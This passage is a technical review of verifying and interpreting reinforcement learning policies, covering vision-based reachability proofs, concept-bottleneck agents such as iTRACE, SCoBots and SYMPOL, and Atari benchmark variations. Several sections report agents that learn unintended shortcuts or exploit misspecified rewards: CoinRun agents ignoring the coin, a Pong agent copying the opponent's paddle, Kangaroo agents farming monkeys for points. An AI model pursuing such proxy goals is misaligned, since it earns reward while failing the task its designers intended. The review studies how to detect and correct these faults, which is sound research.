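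Most recent work tries to verify neural network policies directly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides this work by how far into the future a property reaches. Stepwise properties concern a single decision. For example, a robot with an obstacle straight ahead must not choose "forward", given any error in its distance sensors within a stated range. The robustness checks on Atari Pong tested stepwise properties. Multi-step properties, such as never colliding, concern everything that follows from a starting state. The toy Pong proof established a property of this type.

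Stepwise methods are more mature, partly because they need no model of the environment. However, a policy can pass the check at every step and still reach an unsafe state through small errors that add up. Multi-step methods can detect this, but most assume that the dynamics are known or closely approximated. They also tend to overestimate the set of possible states, and the overestimate grows with every step. Only three of the methods that Marzari and colleagues compare in detail are multi-step, and multi-step methods have no standard set of benchmarks.

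The survey also separates formal guarantees, which hold for every input in the stated range, from probabilistic ones, which bound the probability of a violation or give an answer that is correct with a stated confidence. Researchers accept the weaker probabilistic guarantees because formal ones are hard to compute for large problems. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, and mapping the exact region of states that lead to unsafe actions is harder still. On one small aircraft task, an exact method took almost two hours to map that region, while a probabilistic one covered 90% of it in under a second.

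The policies in these comparisons are modest, including fully connected networks that receive a handful of physical quantities for cart-pole and LunarLander. Marzari and colleagues list agents with memory, teams of agents and transformers (the architecture behind current language models) as open problems. For an agent with memory, the property has to hold for every internal state that a real history could produce, and nobody has a practical way to tell which states those are.

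The robot's property needs an input that means "distance to the obstacle ahead", even when the policy is a network. Trees and short programs help mainly by keeping the query small, but the number of possible path sequences still grows quickly with the number of steps. The 31-node tree has 16 leaves, so 40 steps allow in principle 16⁴⁰ sequences of paths, and the solver has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

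### Proofs about controllers that see images

The best evidence against the need for named features comes from proofs about networks that take images as input and have no bottleneck. Two groups produced such proofs in 2025. Both replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates the image from the state, so the software can follow the complete cycle from state to image to action to next state.

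Ma and colleagues used a conditional generative adversarial network, an image generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. The generator receives the vehicle's state, such as its heading and distance from the centre of the lane, and ten more numbers meant to capture everything else that affects the view, such as lighting and road texture. Their proof assumes that for every state and every real view of it, some setting of these ten numbers produces an image within ε of that view. If this holds and the equations of motion are right, the states the software computes include every state the real vehicle could reach.

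Ma and colleagues call the result semi-probabilistic. It covers the worst case over the ten numbers, but only a sample of starting states. If the software proves that the vehicle stays in its lane for K steps from a share p of N sampled starts, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new start is safe for K steps is at least

$$p - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

They used 2,000 starts. At 95% confidence the subtracted term is 0.03, so proving the policy safe from 1,900 of those starts would guarantee safety from at least 92% of new ones.

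The tasks were taxiing a simulated aircraft and following a lane, both in a driving simulator and with a small physical car. The controllers had considerably higher guaranteed probabilities than those from three earlier methods for safe control. But the images were only 8 by 16 pixels in greyscale, and the controllers first learned by imitating a conventional controller, so the results only partly carry over to agents trained by reward.

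In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained their controllers by reinforcement learning on 96-by-96-pixel images. They argue that the extra numbers in a generator like Ma and colleagues' harm verification. Because these numbers have no physical meaning, the software has to allow for a wide range of them, and so covers many images that the camera would never produce. Their stand-in therefore generates exactly one image for each state.

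The software starts with a box of states, such as all distances and speeds within a small range. It bounds the actions the controller could take anywhere in the box, then uses the equations of motion to compute a box that contains every possible next state. It repeats this for 20 steps. If all the boxes satisfy the property, or if they show that every start in the original box violates it, the case is decided. Otherwise the software splits the original box and tries again until time runs out.

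| Task | Property, over 20 steps | Starting states left undecided | Average gap between real and stand-in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | the car reaches the hilltop | 1.0% | 0.07% |
| Pendulum | the angle falls to 0.15 | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| CartPole | the pole stays within 12 degrees | 8.2% | 0.80% |
| Braking car | no collision, and a stop within 3.5 units of the car ahead | 55.6% | 4.45% |

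The last column is a percentage of each state variable's range. The undecided states matter most for the braking car, which is the task closest to a real safety problem. The stand-in was also least accurate on that task. Twenty steps cover two seconds of braking and less than half a second of pole balancing.

Removing the random numbers from the image generator made the calculated limits 1.9 to 69 times narrower. But the model then produces only one image per state, so it cannot represent changes in lighting, and Geng and colleagues say it may struggle with large lighting variations or cluttered backgrounds. They also trained the model so that the controller would choose the same actions from its images as from real ones. Giving this goal too much weight made the model fit the controller instead of the camera, so the images became much less accurate while the actions hardly changed.

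These papers show that a policy that learns its own features can still be formally verified, so semantic interpretability of the policy is not strictly necessary, at least for small networks and short horizons. But both groups still needed named quantities, such as angle, distance and offset from the lane, to write their properties and as input to their stand-ins. Training the stand-ins required thousands of images labelled with the state, the same kind of data that an extractor needs. For the physical car, Ma and colleagues annotated 400 images by hand.

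Geng and colleagues found that the stand-in and the controller together caused between 67% and 78% of the looseness in their limits, depending on the task. A tree that receives named inputs such as distance and speed directly avoids this, but a proof about such a tree is tighter partly because it leaves out the camera. Including the camera would require proving something about the extractor, which is usually a neural network that processes images.

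### What every proof takes for granted

A proof about a policy with named features shows that the policy is safe if the features are correct and the environment behaves as modeled. In the toy Pong proof, the model has no opponent, and the ball's vertical speed is always at least one unit per step. The cart-pole proofs use approximate physics. Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the system with the camera's stand-in, and they measured how well the stand-in matches the real camera but did not prove it.

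Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to start from named features in safety-critical systems, since most verification needs a model of the dynamics in those terms anyway. That is a fair reason to leave images out of the proof about the policy, but the extractor still has to get the features right when the agent is running.

A proof can allow for some error in the features. Suppose that in the small paddle example the extractor reports d with an error of up to 0.5. If the true distance is 1.4 and the extractor reports 0.9, the tree keeps the paddle still, a drift of 1 carries the ball to 2.4, and the paddle misses a ball it could have caught, so the property the solver proved for exact inputs no longer holds. Adding the error to the constraints shows that the tree still catches every ball within reach as long as the largest drift and the largest error add up to at most 1. The robustness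 distances for Atari Pong similarly show how wrong the features could be at those five states before the action changed.

In practice, the limit of 0.5 given to the solver comes from measuring the extractor's error on a set of test images. If the extractor mistakes a digit of the score for the ball, the error can be half the height of the screen, and the proof does not apply.

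## Experiments on extracting named features from images

A proof about a Pong policy assumes that the extractor measures the ball's height correctly, so the safety of an agent that receives only screen images depends on where its named features come from. People can choose the features and label example images, or a simulator or object detector can supply the positions of objects. More recently, researchers have had a vision-language model propose the features and write code to compute them.

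### Features that people specify and label

Designers of concept bottleneck policies often train the extractor and the rest of the network together by minimising

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda L_C$$

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which training lowers to make the agent collect more reward. L_C is the concept loss, which measures how far the predicted features are from people's labels. For a quantity such as the ball's height, L_C is typically the squared error. The number λ sets how much the labels count relative to reward.

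If λ is zero, the network still has an output called "ball above paddle", but only reward shapes it. It can then settle on any mixture of quantities that works, as in the rotated lander. A small λ can also let reward pull a feature far from its label. Suppose the correct value is 1, the concept loss is (1 − ĉ)², and L_RL falls by 0.2 for each unit by which the output ĉ falls. The two pulls balance when

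$$2\lambda(1-\hat{c}) = 0.2$$

With λ = 1, the output settles at 0.9, which a reader would still take as "yes". With λ = 0.1, it settles at 0, although the correct value is 1.

A large λ keeps the features close to their labels, but if L_C covers every training image, a person has to label each one as the agent produces it. The agent often produces millions of images, and they change as it improves.

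*Concept-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Limited to No Human Labels* (Ye et al., 2024) presents LICORICE, an algorithm that reduces the amount of human labelling needed. It alternates between learning concepts and training the policy, so that the labels can cover the states the agent currently visits. It also trains several concept predictors and uses them to pick the images most worth labelling. Because neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical, it tries to avoid labelling similar images. In three environments, it needed 500 or fewer concept labels.

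That makes human labelling practical, at least for simple environments. It also means rare events may have no labels. If a hazard appears in one frame in 1,000 and someone labels 500 frames chosen at random, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains it. Choosing images on which the predictors disagree may help, but predictors trained without examples of the hazard can all assign a high probability to its absence.

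Even with cheaper labels, researchers have to choose which concepts to label. In 2026, Raman and colleagues still described this choice as slow, costly and dependent on expertise, so they tried to automate it.

### What an unnamed channel costs the reader

When designers leave something the task needs out of the named features, they can add unnamed numbers to the agent's input. In 2023, Zabounidis and colleagues gave 23 such numbers to the defenders in a game of tag. This helped the defenders win, but naming the missing quantities helped more.

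How much readability the channel costs depends on how far it can move a decision. Suppose a policy scores each action with a weighted sum of named features c and unnamed numbers z:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i w_{a,i}\,c_i + \sum_j v_{a,j}\,z_j$$

Suppose the named features give "chase" a 2-point lead over "hold" in some state. If the 23 unnamed numbers all lie between −1 and 1, and the two actions' weights on each number differ by at most 0.05, the unnamed numbers can shift the comparison by at most 1.15 points. The agent will therefore chase, and a reader can be sure of this without knowing what the unnamed numbers mean. If the weights can differ by 0.1, the possible shift is 2.3 points, and the named features alone no longer determine the choice.

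Such a limit is easy to compute when the policy is a weighted sum. If a neural network combines the named and unnamed numbers, bounding the channel's effect requires a verification tool, and the bound may be too loose to be useful.

### Objects from a simulator or a detector

A simulator uses the ball's position to draw it, so it can supply that position without any labelling. Qian and colleagues used simulator values in their LunarLander trees, and Verma and colleagues used them in their racing programs.

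*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes INTERPRETER, a method that learns tree policies over extracted objects and writes them as Python programs. A person who finds a bad rule can edit that line of the program. The paper's argument for using objects is based partly on earlier work with Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. The paper also warns that a transparent policy is not necessarily interpretable.

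When the features come from a simulator or an object detector, the vocabulary is limited to what its programmers or designers thought to include. A detector for cars and pedestrians has no output for a ladder lying in the road. By 2024, another group had tried to avoid this limit in Atari games by taking features from the instruction manuals and looking for the corresponding objects on the screen, but they reported that the extracted features could be noisy and inconsistent.

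A simulator's numbers can also differ from what the picture shows. In the first version of *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models*, Li and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole using images. These agents did worse than agents that received the simulator's numbers, which Li and colleagues attributed to a gap between the simulated physics and the rendered images. A person could therefore label the pole's angle exactly as drawn and still not match the simulator's value.

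### How iTRACE gets features without human labels

Li and colleagues set out to automate both the choice of features and the labelling. They called their system SILVA in the first version of the paper and iTRACE in the revised version of June 2025. They kept the Atari game Skiing as a test and replaced the other two, Boxing and cart-pole. The new ones are Highway, in which the agent drives a car through traffic, and BabyAI, the grid world in which it walks to a red ball. The system works as follows:

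1. A vision-language model receives a description of the environment and some example images. It lists the features that matter and marks those, such as speed, that need more than one frame.
2. Segment Anything, a general-purpose image model, divides each image into regions. The vision-language model labels the regions in a few examples as "skier", "tree" and so on.
3. Using these examples, the vision-language model writes a Python function that computes the features from an image and its regions. Where a feature needs more than one frame, it writes a further function that compares two images.
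4. It does this 50 times. Li and colleagues discard the functions that crash or give constant outputs on a test set of 1,000 images. They keep the function whose outputs most often agree with those of the others.
5. A small neural network learns to reproduce that function's outputs directly from images. In the first version, it learned from 7,000 images, with another 3,000 for validation and testing.
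6. Reinforcement learning trains a decision tree policy on the network's outputs.

For Skiing, the model proposed seven features: the horizontal positions of the next gate's two poles, the gate's height on the screen, the position of the nearest tree, and the skier's horizontal position and speed. Most people could read this list once and see why each item is there.

People influenced the choice of features more than the word "automated" implies, because Li and colleagues wrote descriptions that go well beyond the rules of the games. For Highway, they explained that nearby cars ahead and in the adjacent lanes pose the most immediate risk, and the model then selected exactly those cars. For BabyAI, they warned against turning towards an occupied square, and the model's list included a feature for whether the square on each side is blocked. The model still had to turn this advice into features,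 but it did not have to work out which cars mattered most in Highway.

The prompt also limits the features to what the agent needs to choose its next move, which leaves out the type and colour of objects that don't affect that choice. In BabyAI, a key, a box and a wall therefore all become "blocked". These features are enough for reaching the ball, but they can't express a rule that the agent should avoid one particular box. Decision-Relevant Selection also leaves out hazards that don't affect reward, but in this case the designers' instructions cause the omission.

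### Why the model writes code, and how the vote works

A simpler system would ask the vision-language model for the features of every image. Ye et al. (2024) used such models to infer concepts and reported a minimal loss of performance. Li et al. considered this approach too unreliable for positions. When they showed ChatGPT a Skiing scene with a labelled grid, it wrongly placed one tree just above another. They attribute such errors to the way these models divide images into patches. A single image is weak evidence, and newer models may do better. The two findings are also compatible, because an agent can sometimes play well with features that are partly wrong.

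Converting the published percentages into numbers of functions shows how the vote went:

| Environment | Functions written | Crashed | Constant outputs | Left to vote | In the winning group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 50 | 4 | 0 | 46 | 36 |
| BabyAI | 50 | 4 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| Highway | 50 | 0 | 45 | 5 | 2 |

In Skiing, 36 functions agreed, but in BabyAI and Highway the winning group had only two. Li and colleagues explain that the functions scaled relative distances differently, so correct functions could end up in different groups. If so, the vote partly measured which scaling convention was most common.

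Even a large majority would show only that the functions agree. They all came from the same prompt, and in the first version they also came from the same model, at a setting meant to make its answers repeatable. If the examples lead the model to mistake a decoration for the skier, many of the functions will probably make the same mistake.

The published prompt for this step also seems to have a condition reversed. A model that followed it literally would skip every feature that needs only one frame, which are the ones the function is supposed to compute. This might explain some of the constant outputs in BabyAI and Highway, though Skiing had none.

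The rule against constant outputs is a worse problem for safety. It works only if every feature varies somewhere in the 1,000 images. Suppose the list included "person on the road", and a person appeared in one frame in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 images would have a 90% chance of containing no people. A correct function would answer "no" every time and Li and colleagues would discard it, while a function that raised false alarms would stay in the vote.

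### Why a network replaces the code

Segment Anything is slow, and the generated code processes images one at a time. Segmenting a batch of 64 BabyAI images and running the code on them took 377 seconds, while the small network took 0.11 seconds. At those rates, extracting features from a million frames would take about 68 days with segmentation and code, and about half an hour with the network.

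The speed-up in BabyAI and Highway ranged from about 1,100 to 3,400 times, depending on the batch size. Li and colleagues also report a speed-up of roughly 20,000 times, but this appears to apply only to Skiing, for which they used a simpler network. Either speed-up makes training practical, but the network is another component that can get a feature wrong.

### From features to an action

The policy is an Interpretable Control Tree, which Li and colleagues adapted from an earlier tree for continuous control. Each decision node i has a weight w for every feature, a threshold b and a steepness α, but it tests only the feature k with the largest weight, ignoring signs. During training, its output is

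$$y_i = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(w_i^k x^k - b_i)\big), \qquad k = \arg\max_j |w_i^j|$$

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Picking the largest weight is an abrupt choice, and gradient-based training needs to know the effect of small changes. The tree therefore uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax:

$$f(w_i)^k = \frac{\exp\big((w_i^k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((w_i^j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

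The g's are random numbers that let training try different features, and a lower τ brings the result closer to selecting a single feature. When the finished tree runs, each node outputs y = 1 if α(wx − b) is above zero and y = 0 otherwise. For example, a node with w = 2, b = 1 and a positive α outputs 1 when its feature exceeds 0.5.

Each leaf d computes a score from a few features:

$$(u_d \circ \beta_d)^\top (u_d \circ x) + u_d^\top \phi_d, \qquad u_d = h\big(\mathrm{softmax}(|\theta_d|)\big)$$

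The symbol ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The function h assigns 1 to the few features with the largest selector weights θ and 0 to the rest, so u drops most features. The β's are the weights of the remaining features, and the φ's are offsets. When the agent chooses among separate actions, the leaf has one such formula for each action, and a softmax turns their scores into probabilities.

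Consider again Li and colleagues' example of a BabyAI agent with a wall to its left, open floor ahead and an object in view. If the object is the ball, three squares straight ahead, the features are:

- left blocked: 1
- front blocked: 0
- right blocked: 0
- ball exists: 1
- ball position: (0, 3)

Suppose the left is blocked and the front is not, so the tree's two tests lead to a leaf that uses only the ball's distance ahead. With made-up weights, "forward" scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 = 2.5, "turn right" scores 0.5 and "turn left" scores −0.5. The probabilities are 84% for forward, 11% for right and 4% for left.

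But the policy samples its action from these probabilities, so in this invented case the agent turns to face the wall about once in 24 such decisions. Because a softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, nobody could prove that the agent never turns towards a wall, however sensible the tree looks. Always taking the most probable action would remove this problem, and a designer would want to verify that version of the policy.

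If the network's score for "ball exists" is 0.5 or lower, the ball's position becomes the placeholder (0, −5). In the same leaf, "forward" then scores −3.9, and the agent turns right 72% of the time. Turning is a reasonable way to look for a missing ball, but a drop in the detector's score from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to switch the agent from walking to turning, even if the ball hasn't moved.

### How well the agents played

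On Skiing, BabyAI and Highway, the tree scored higher than a neural network given the same named features, and about as high as a convolutional network trained directly on images. The first version reports a similar pattern for Skiing, Boxing and cart-pole. Li and colleagues also had the vision-language model write a decision tree itself, without reinforcement learning, and concluded that such models could not produce valid policies on their own.

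These results are good evidence that a few named features can be enough for simple games. The tree outperformed the neural network on the same features, but this doesn't show that trees use named features better in general. A large enough network can approximate anything a small tree does, so the network probably did worse because it was harder to train or less well tuned.

The convolutional network is also a poor upper bound on performance, although Li and colleagues describe it as one. In cart-pole, their tree beat the network because the network had failed to capture the pole's angle. Policies given the simulator's own numbers did better than both.

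### How accurate the features were

In the first version, the mean squared error of the extractor network was below 0.02 for every feature. The prompts call for positions as fractions of the image, so a mean squared error of 0.02 would mean that a position is typically off by √0.02 ≈ 0.14, or about a seventh of the screen. The actual errors may have been well below this limit.

Speeds can be less accurate than positions because the system computes them by subtracting one position from the next. If the errors in two frames are independent and each has a mean squared error of e, the difference has a mean squared error of 2e. If e is at the limit of 0.02, the speed would typically be off by a fifth of the screen per step, enough to get the skier's direction wrong. If the network makes the same mistake in both frames, the errors cancel.

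The error table in the revised version seems to mix two measures. The values 1.000 for BabyAI and 0.948 for Highway are probably accuracies for yes-or-no features rather than large errors. Only one value, 1.153, appears to be a large error, and it seems to be for the position of the car ahead in the agent's own lane. This reading fits Li and colleagues' statement that their errors are low with a single exception.

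How serious an error of 1.153 is depends on the units. If the position is a fraction of the image, the typical error is wider than the image. The network may well use other units, as the placeholder of −5 in BabyAI suggests. The error still matters, because this is the car the agent is most likely to hit, and a rule about keeping a safe distance can't be more reliable than the distance it receives.

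All these figures compare the network with the generated code, whose outputs Li and colleagues call "ground truth". If the code mistakes a tree trunk for a gate pole and the network copies the mistake perfectly, the measured error is zero. In cart-pole, the network closely matched the code, but its features differed from the simulator's true values and the policies performed worse. Comparing the features with the simulators' own object positions, or with a few hundred human labels, would have been a much better test of whether the features match their names.

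The claim that vision-language models match human performance at defining and extracting features also has little support, because the error table includes no human results.

Li and colleagues also did some steps by hand. They adapted the two-frame function so that it could use the network on many images at once. They say that its logic stayed exactly the same, which is easy to believe for a simple subtraction. They also chose a different network design for each environment. BabyAI has one network to detect obstacles and the ball and another to locate the ball, while Highway has three additional networks for the positions of nearby cars.

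Li and colleagues also did not measure how readable their trees are. Kohler and colleagues note that there are no clear metrics for a policy's interpretability, so any claim that a policy is interpretable depends on the definition used. Li and colleagues acknowledge in the first version of their paper that the system still relies on black-box models to generate its features.

### Robots that choose skills from named concepts

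*ConceptTree* (2026) applies a similar design to robot manipulation. A decision tree at most seven levels deep uses learned concepts to choose the robot's next high-level skill, such as picking something up.

The tree chose skills much more reliably than a single vision-language model did. It also beat two other concept bottleneck designs, which did poorly as the tasks became more complex, so named concepts alone were not enough to make the robot's choices reliable.

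The most informative comparison is with ConceptSLC, which uses the same learned concepts but replaces the tree with a sparse linear model. The tree did better on tasks that depend on earlier events or are visually demanding, and the linear model did slightly better on an easier task. Since the concepts were the same, the difference must come from the decision rule. This is stronger evidence for using trees than the iTRACE comparison with a neural network, because both rules here are fairly readable.

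The tree's explanations for its choices also used fewer concepts and shorter paths. They should therefore be quicker to read, but the length of a path doesn't show whether the robot correctly identified what it was holding.

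## Experiments in which named features exposed unintended behaviour

An agent's rule is worth reading mainly because the agent can earn full reward while doing something its designers did not intend. The standard demonstration of this, from 2021, used agents with no named features.

### CoinRun

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents from pixels on 100,000 generated levels. The coin was the only source of points, worth 10, and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

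The researchers then put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Nobody could have told from the training scores whether an agent was going for the coin or simply running right, because in every training level both behaviours ended in the same place and earned the same 10 points. Testing on new levels from the same generator, the usual check for memorisation, would have produced good scores too.

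An agent that falls into the first pit also fails to collect the coin, so Langosco and colleagues needed a way to tell goal misgeneralisation from incompetence. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that the agent pursues some goal, which gives the path the probability p_agt(τ), averaged over possible goals. The other is that it reacts to its surroundings by a fixed rule, which gives the probability p_dev(τ), averaged over possible rules. Goal misgeneralisation means low reward together with

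$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$$

on average over the agent's paths. They computed both in a small grid world with simulated paths. Paths that led to where the goal had been in training were about eight million times more probable if the agent was pursuing a goal. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the fixed rule was the better explanation.

The CoinRun agents might have learned either to run right or to head for the end wall, since both would produce the same behaviour. To distinguish between these explanations, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it carried on through. Yet the agents' value estimates were highest just in front of the wall, so inferring their goal from the value function would have given the wrong answer. In 950 images, a visible coin made no significant difference to these estimates.

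Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the fault and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin after further training on levels with moved coins, without any information about reward in those levels. All these remedies require someone to think of making levels in which the coin is not at the very end.

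### From objects to relations to a tree

Named features give people another way to notice such a fault. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, which choose an action in three steps:

$$s_t \xrightarrow{\ \omega\ } \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\ \mu\ } \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\ \rho\ } a_t$$

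1. An extractor ω turns the latest frames, s_t, into a list of objects, Ω_t. Each object has a class (such as "ball"), a current and a previous position, a size, a colour and sometimes an orientation.
2. Functions μ that people have written in advance turn the objects into relations, Γ_t, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree ρ tests these relations and selects the action, a_t.

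Delfosse and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network on the relations, then distilled the network into the tree with VIPER. In one Skiing decision, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance to the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels.

The relations matter because each test in the tree uses a single number. If the tree receives only the heights of the ball and the paddle, determining which is higher takes a different threshold for each range of heights. If it receives the vertical distance between them, it needs only one test. Removing the relations lowered the trees' scores in six of the nine Atari games that Delfosse and colleagues tried. It noticeably affected the neural networks in only one, since a network can compute the differences itself.

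Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots did at least as well as pixel agents in all nine games, but in their Boxing results, SCoBots with human guidance scored 69, compared with 90 for the pixel agents and 97 for SCoBots without guidance. The pixel agents' scores also depended heavily on the settings. In Kangaroo, they scored 790 on the version used for the comparison and 13,297 on an older one.

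### What the Pong tree tested

An unguided Pong agent played well, but in the decision that Delfosse and colleagues illustrate, its decision tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

They found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. They recorded the heights of the ball and the paddle every ten frames during 100,000 frames of random play. The Pearson correlation was 99.6%, so a straight-line prediction from one height accounts for about 99.2% of the variation in the other. Kendall's coefficient, which compares rankings, was 96.4%, so between two moments picked at random, the ball and the paddle move in the same direction about 98% of the time.

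An agent can therefore return the ball by copying its opponent's movements, and it would earn little extra reward by tracking the ball instead. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle was also the more reliable signal, because the ball flickers on screen.

To check their reading of the tree, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBots agent and the pixel agents all fell to the level of random play, which loses about 21–0.

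Importance maps, a kind of saliency map, had not revealed the unintended behaviour. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent watched the ball and aimed it past the opponent, but this is also consistent with an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to position its own.

Nobody could read the pixel agents' rules, so the evidence that they used the same shortcut comes from altered games. Failure when the opponent is hidden is fairly weak evidence by itself, because a network may fail on any unfamiliar picture. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used a version that keeps everything visible but freezes the opponent while the ball travels towards the agent. A pixel agent trained with PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15, which is hard to explain unless it was using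 the opponent's movements.

Delfosse and colleagues repaired their agent by deleting the opponent from its list of objects and training it again. The new agent played well with the opponent visible or hidden. In the ordinary game it scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the agent that could see the opponent. (Bastani and colleagues' 2018 tree for Atari Pong had no feature for the opponent either, and it reached the perfect score.)

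The agent with named features still learned the shortcut, and its performance collapsed as badly as that of the pixel agents. The names helped afterwards, because people could see the opponent's paddle in the tree and remove it by deleting one entry. To do the same for a pixel agent, they would have had to edit the opponent out of every training image.

Deleting the opponent's entry from the input features was harmless because an agent can win at Pong without seeing its opponent. The same deletion would make an agent fail at tag, where it has to know where the other player is. The deletion also worked because the remaining features were exact positions, which could not leak information about the opponent.

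### When the reward is wrong

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. Agents tend to learn to punch monkeys on the bottom floor instead, because that earns more points than climbing.

The problem in Kangaroo differs from the one in Pong. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on its training reward once conditions change. The Kangaroo agents scored well on their training reward, but the reward itself was wrong. SCoBots without guidance averaged 2,777 points, about 91% of the way from random play to the human score, without completing the level.

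Delfosse and colleagues added a reward written in named quantities. They describe it as based on the distance to the joey, but their published code rewards the agent for following the route, by moving left on even-numbered floors, right on odd-numbered floors, and up on any floor. For example, moving 2 pixels left and 5 pixels up on an even-numbered floor gives a reward of 2 + 5/5 = 3. With this reward, the agents completed the level in every evaluation and averaged 4,050 points.

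Named features were more useful for correcting this fault than for finding it, because anyone watching the agent would have seen it stay at the bottom punching monkeys.

A reward defined with named features can also encourage the wrong behaviour. In Skiing, the game penalises the agent for time at every step and doesn't reward it for passing gates until the end. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the agent's horizontal distance to the two flags of the next gate, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for downhill speed. The resulting agents averaged −6,530 points, compared with −23,004 without the extra rewards and −4,336 for people. The flaw in the first reward was easy to understand and correct, but only after an agent had been trained on it.

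### What the SCoBots tests leave open

The SCoBots agents received object positions from OCAtari, software that reads them almost perfectly from the game's memory, so they did not have to find objects on the screen. To imitate a real object extractor, Delfosse and colleagues made OCAtari miss objects with a probability of 5% and added random errors to each coordinate, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.

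Speed estimates are less reliable than position estimates because they depend on two successive frames. If misses are independent, the agent receives the positions of both the ball and its own paddle in two successive frames only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, and the typical error along each axis grows from 3 pixels for position to about 4.2 pixels per step for speed.

The agents learned about as well with this noise as without it in every game except Kangaroo. But these agents chose their actions with neural networks, so the test doesn't show how well a tree would play with noisy features, or whether it would stay small enough to read. The simulated position errors also average to zero, while a real extractor's errors may not.

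The guidance came from people who already knew the games. Delfosse and colleagues decided which features to delete for each game and simulated the expert feedback. In Pong, they had to recognise that the distance between the paddles was an odd basis for a decision, and then investigate how the opponent moves. A newcomer to the game might have mistaken the use of that distance for good tactics.

A list of objects can also be too limited for the task. An agent playing Ms. Pac-Man has to find its way through a maze, and Delfosse and colleagues leave maze features to future work.

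### SYMPOL and the agent that followed the wall

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) found a similar fault using SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning. SYMPOL involves no distillation, so the tree people read is exactly the policy that training produced. After pruning, the trees averaged about 50 nodes.

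Marton and colleagues trained a SYMPOL agent, whose policy is a decision tree, in DistShift, a grid world in which the agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. It solved the task consistently. From the tree, they could see that the agent had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which in this level amounts to following the wall. It had not learned to look for the goal, which was always in the top right corner.

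When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then trained a new tree with both in random positions. It learned to recognise the goal and walk to it, and solved the randomised levels. In this case, changing the training environment fixed the fault that the original tree had revealed.

Marton and colleagues report that neural network policies failed in the same way, and argue that finding the fault in such policies would require external tools or complex test cases. That seems overstated in this case, because the designers of DistShift built it to test for misgeneralisation, and the test that confirmed the fault only moved the goal and the lava. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents the case again and cites the SCoBots results in support.

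Training trees directly can also reduce performance. In LunarLander, SYMPOL scored −57 and a neural network scored 241, so designers might reject the readable agent before anyone inspects it.

### Making the games easier

Standard Atari games have no variations, so researchers who train and test on them can't detect this kind of fault. *HackAtari* (2024) therefore introduced 50 variations on 16 games. By 2025, Blüml and colleagues had more than 224 variations, which they made by changing values in the game's memory. Most of them should make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. These are some of the scores for agents trained from pixels with three common algorithms, before and after the change:

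| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

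The IMPALA agent lost little in Pong, so training does not always lead to the shortcut.

Blüml and colleagues also tested about 130 people, each on one of 15 games and a variation of it. Average scores rose from the original to the variation in 13 of the games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze.

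SCoBots lost the least of all the agents tested, with an overall drop of 20%. Colour changes had very little effect on agents that receive objects instead of pixels. But most gameplay changes still caused large drops, and Blüml and colleagues conclude that object features help but are not enough.

They interpret the drops as evidence that agents choose "the right actions for the wrong reasons". The Pong result supports this, but the Kangaroo scores are harder to interpret because removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them. An agent might score zero because it has the wrong goal and patrols the bottom floor looking for monkeys, or because it has lost its competence and gets stuck against a wall. Someone has to watch the agent or read its rule to tell which.

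### Whether testing alone would have found the faults

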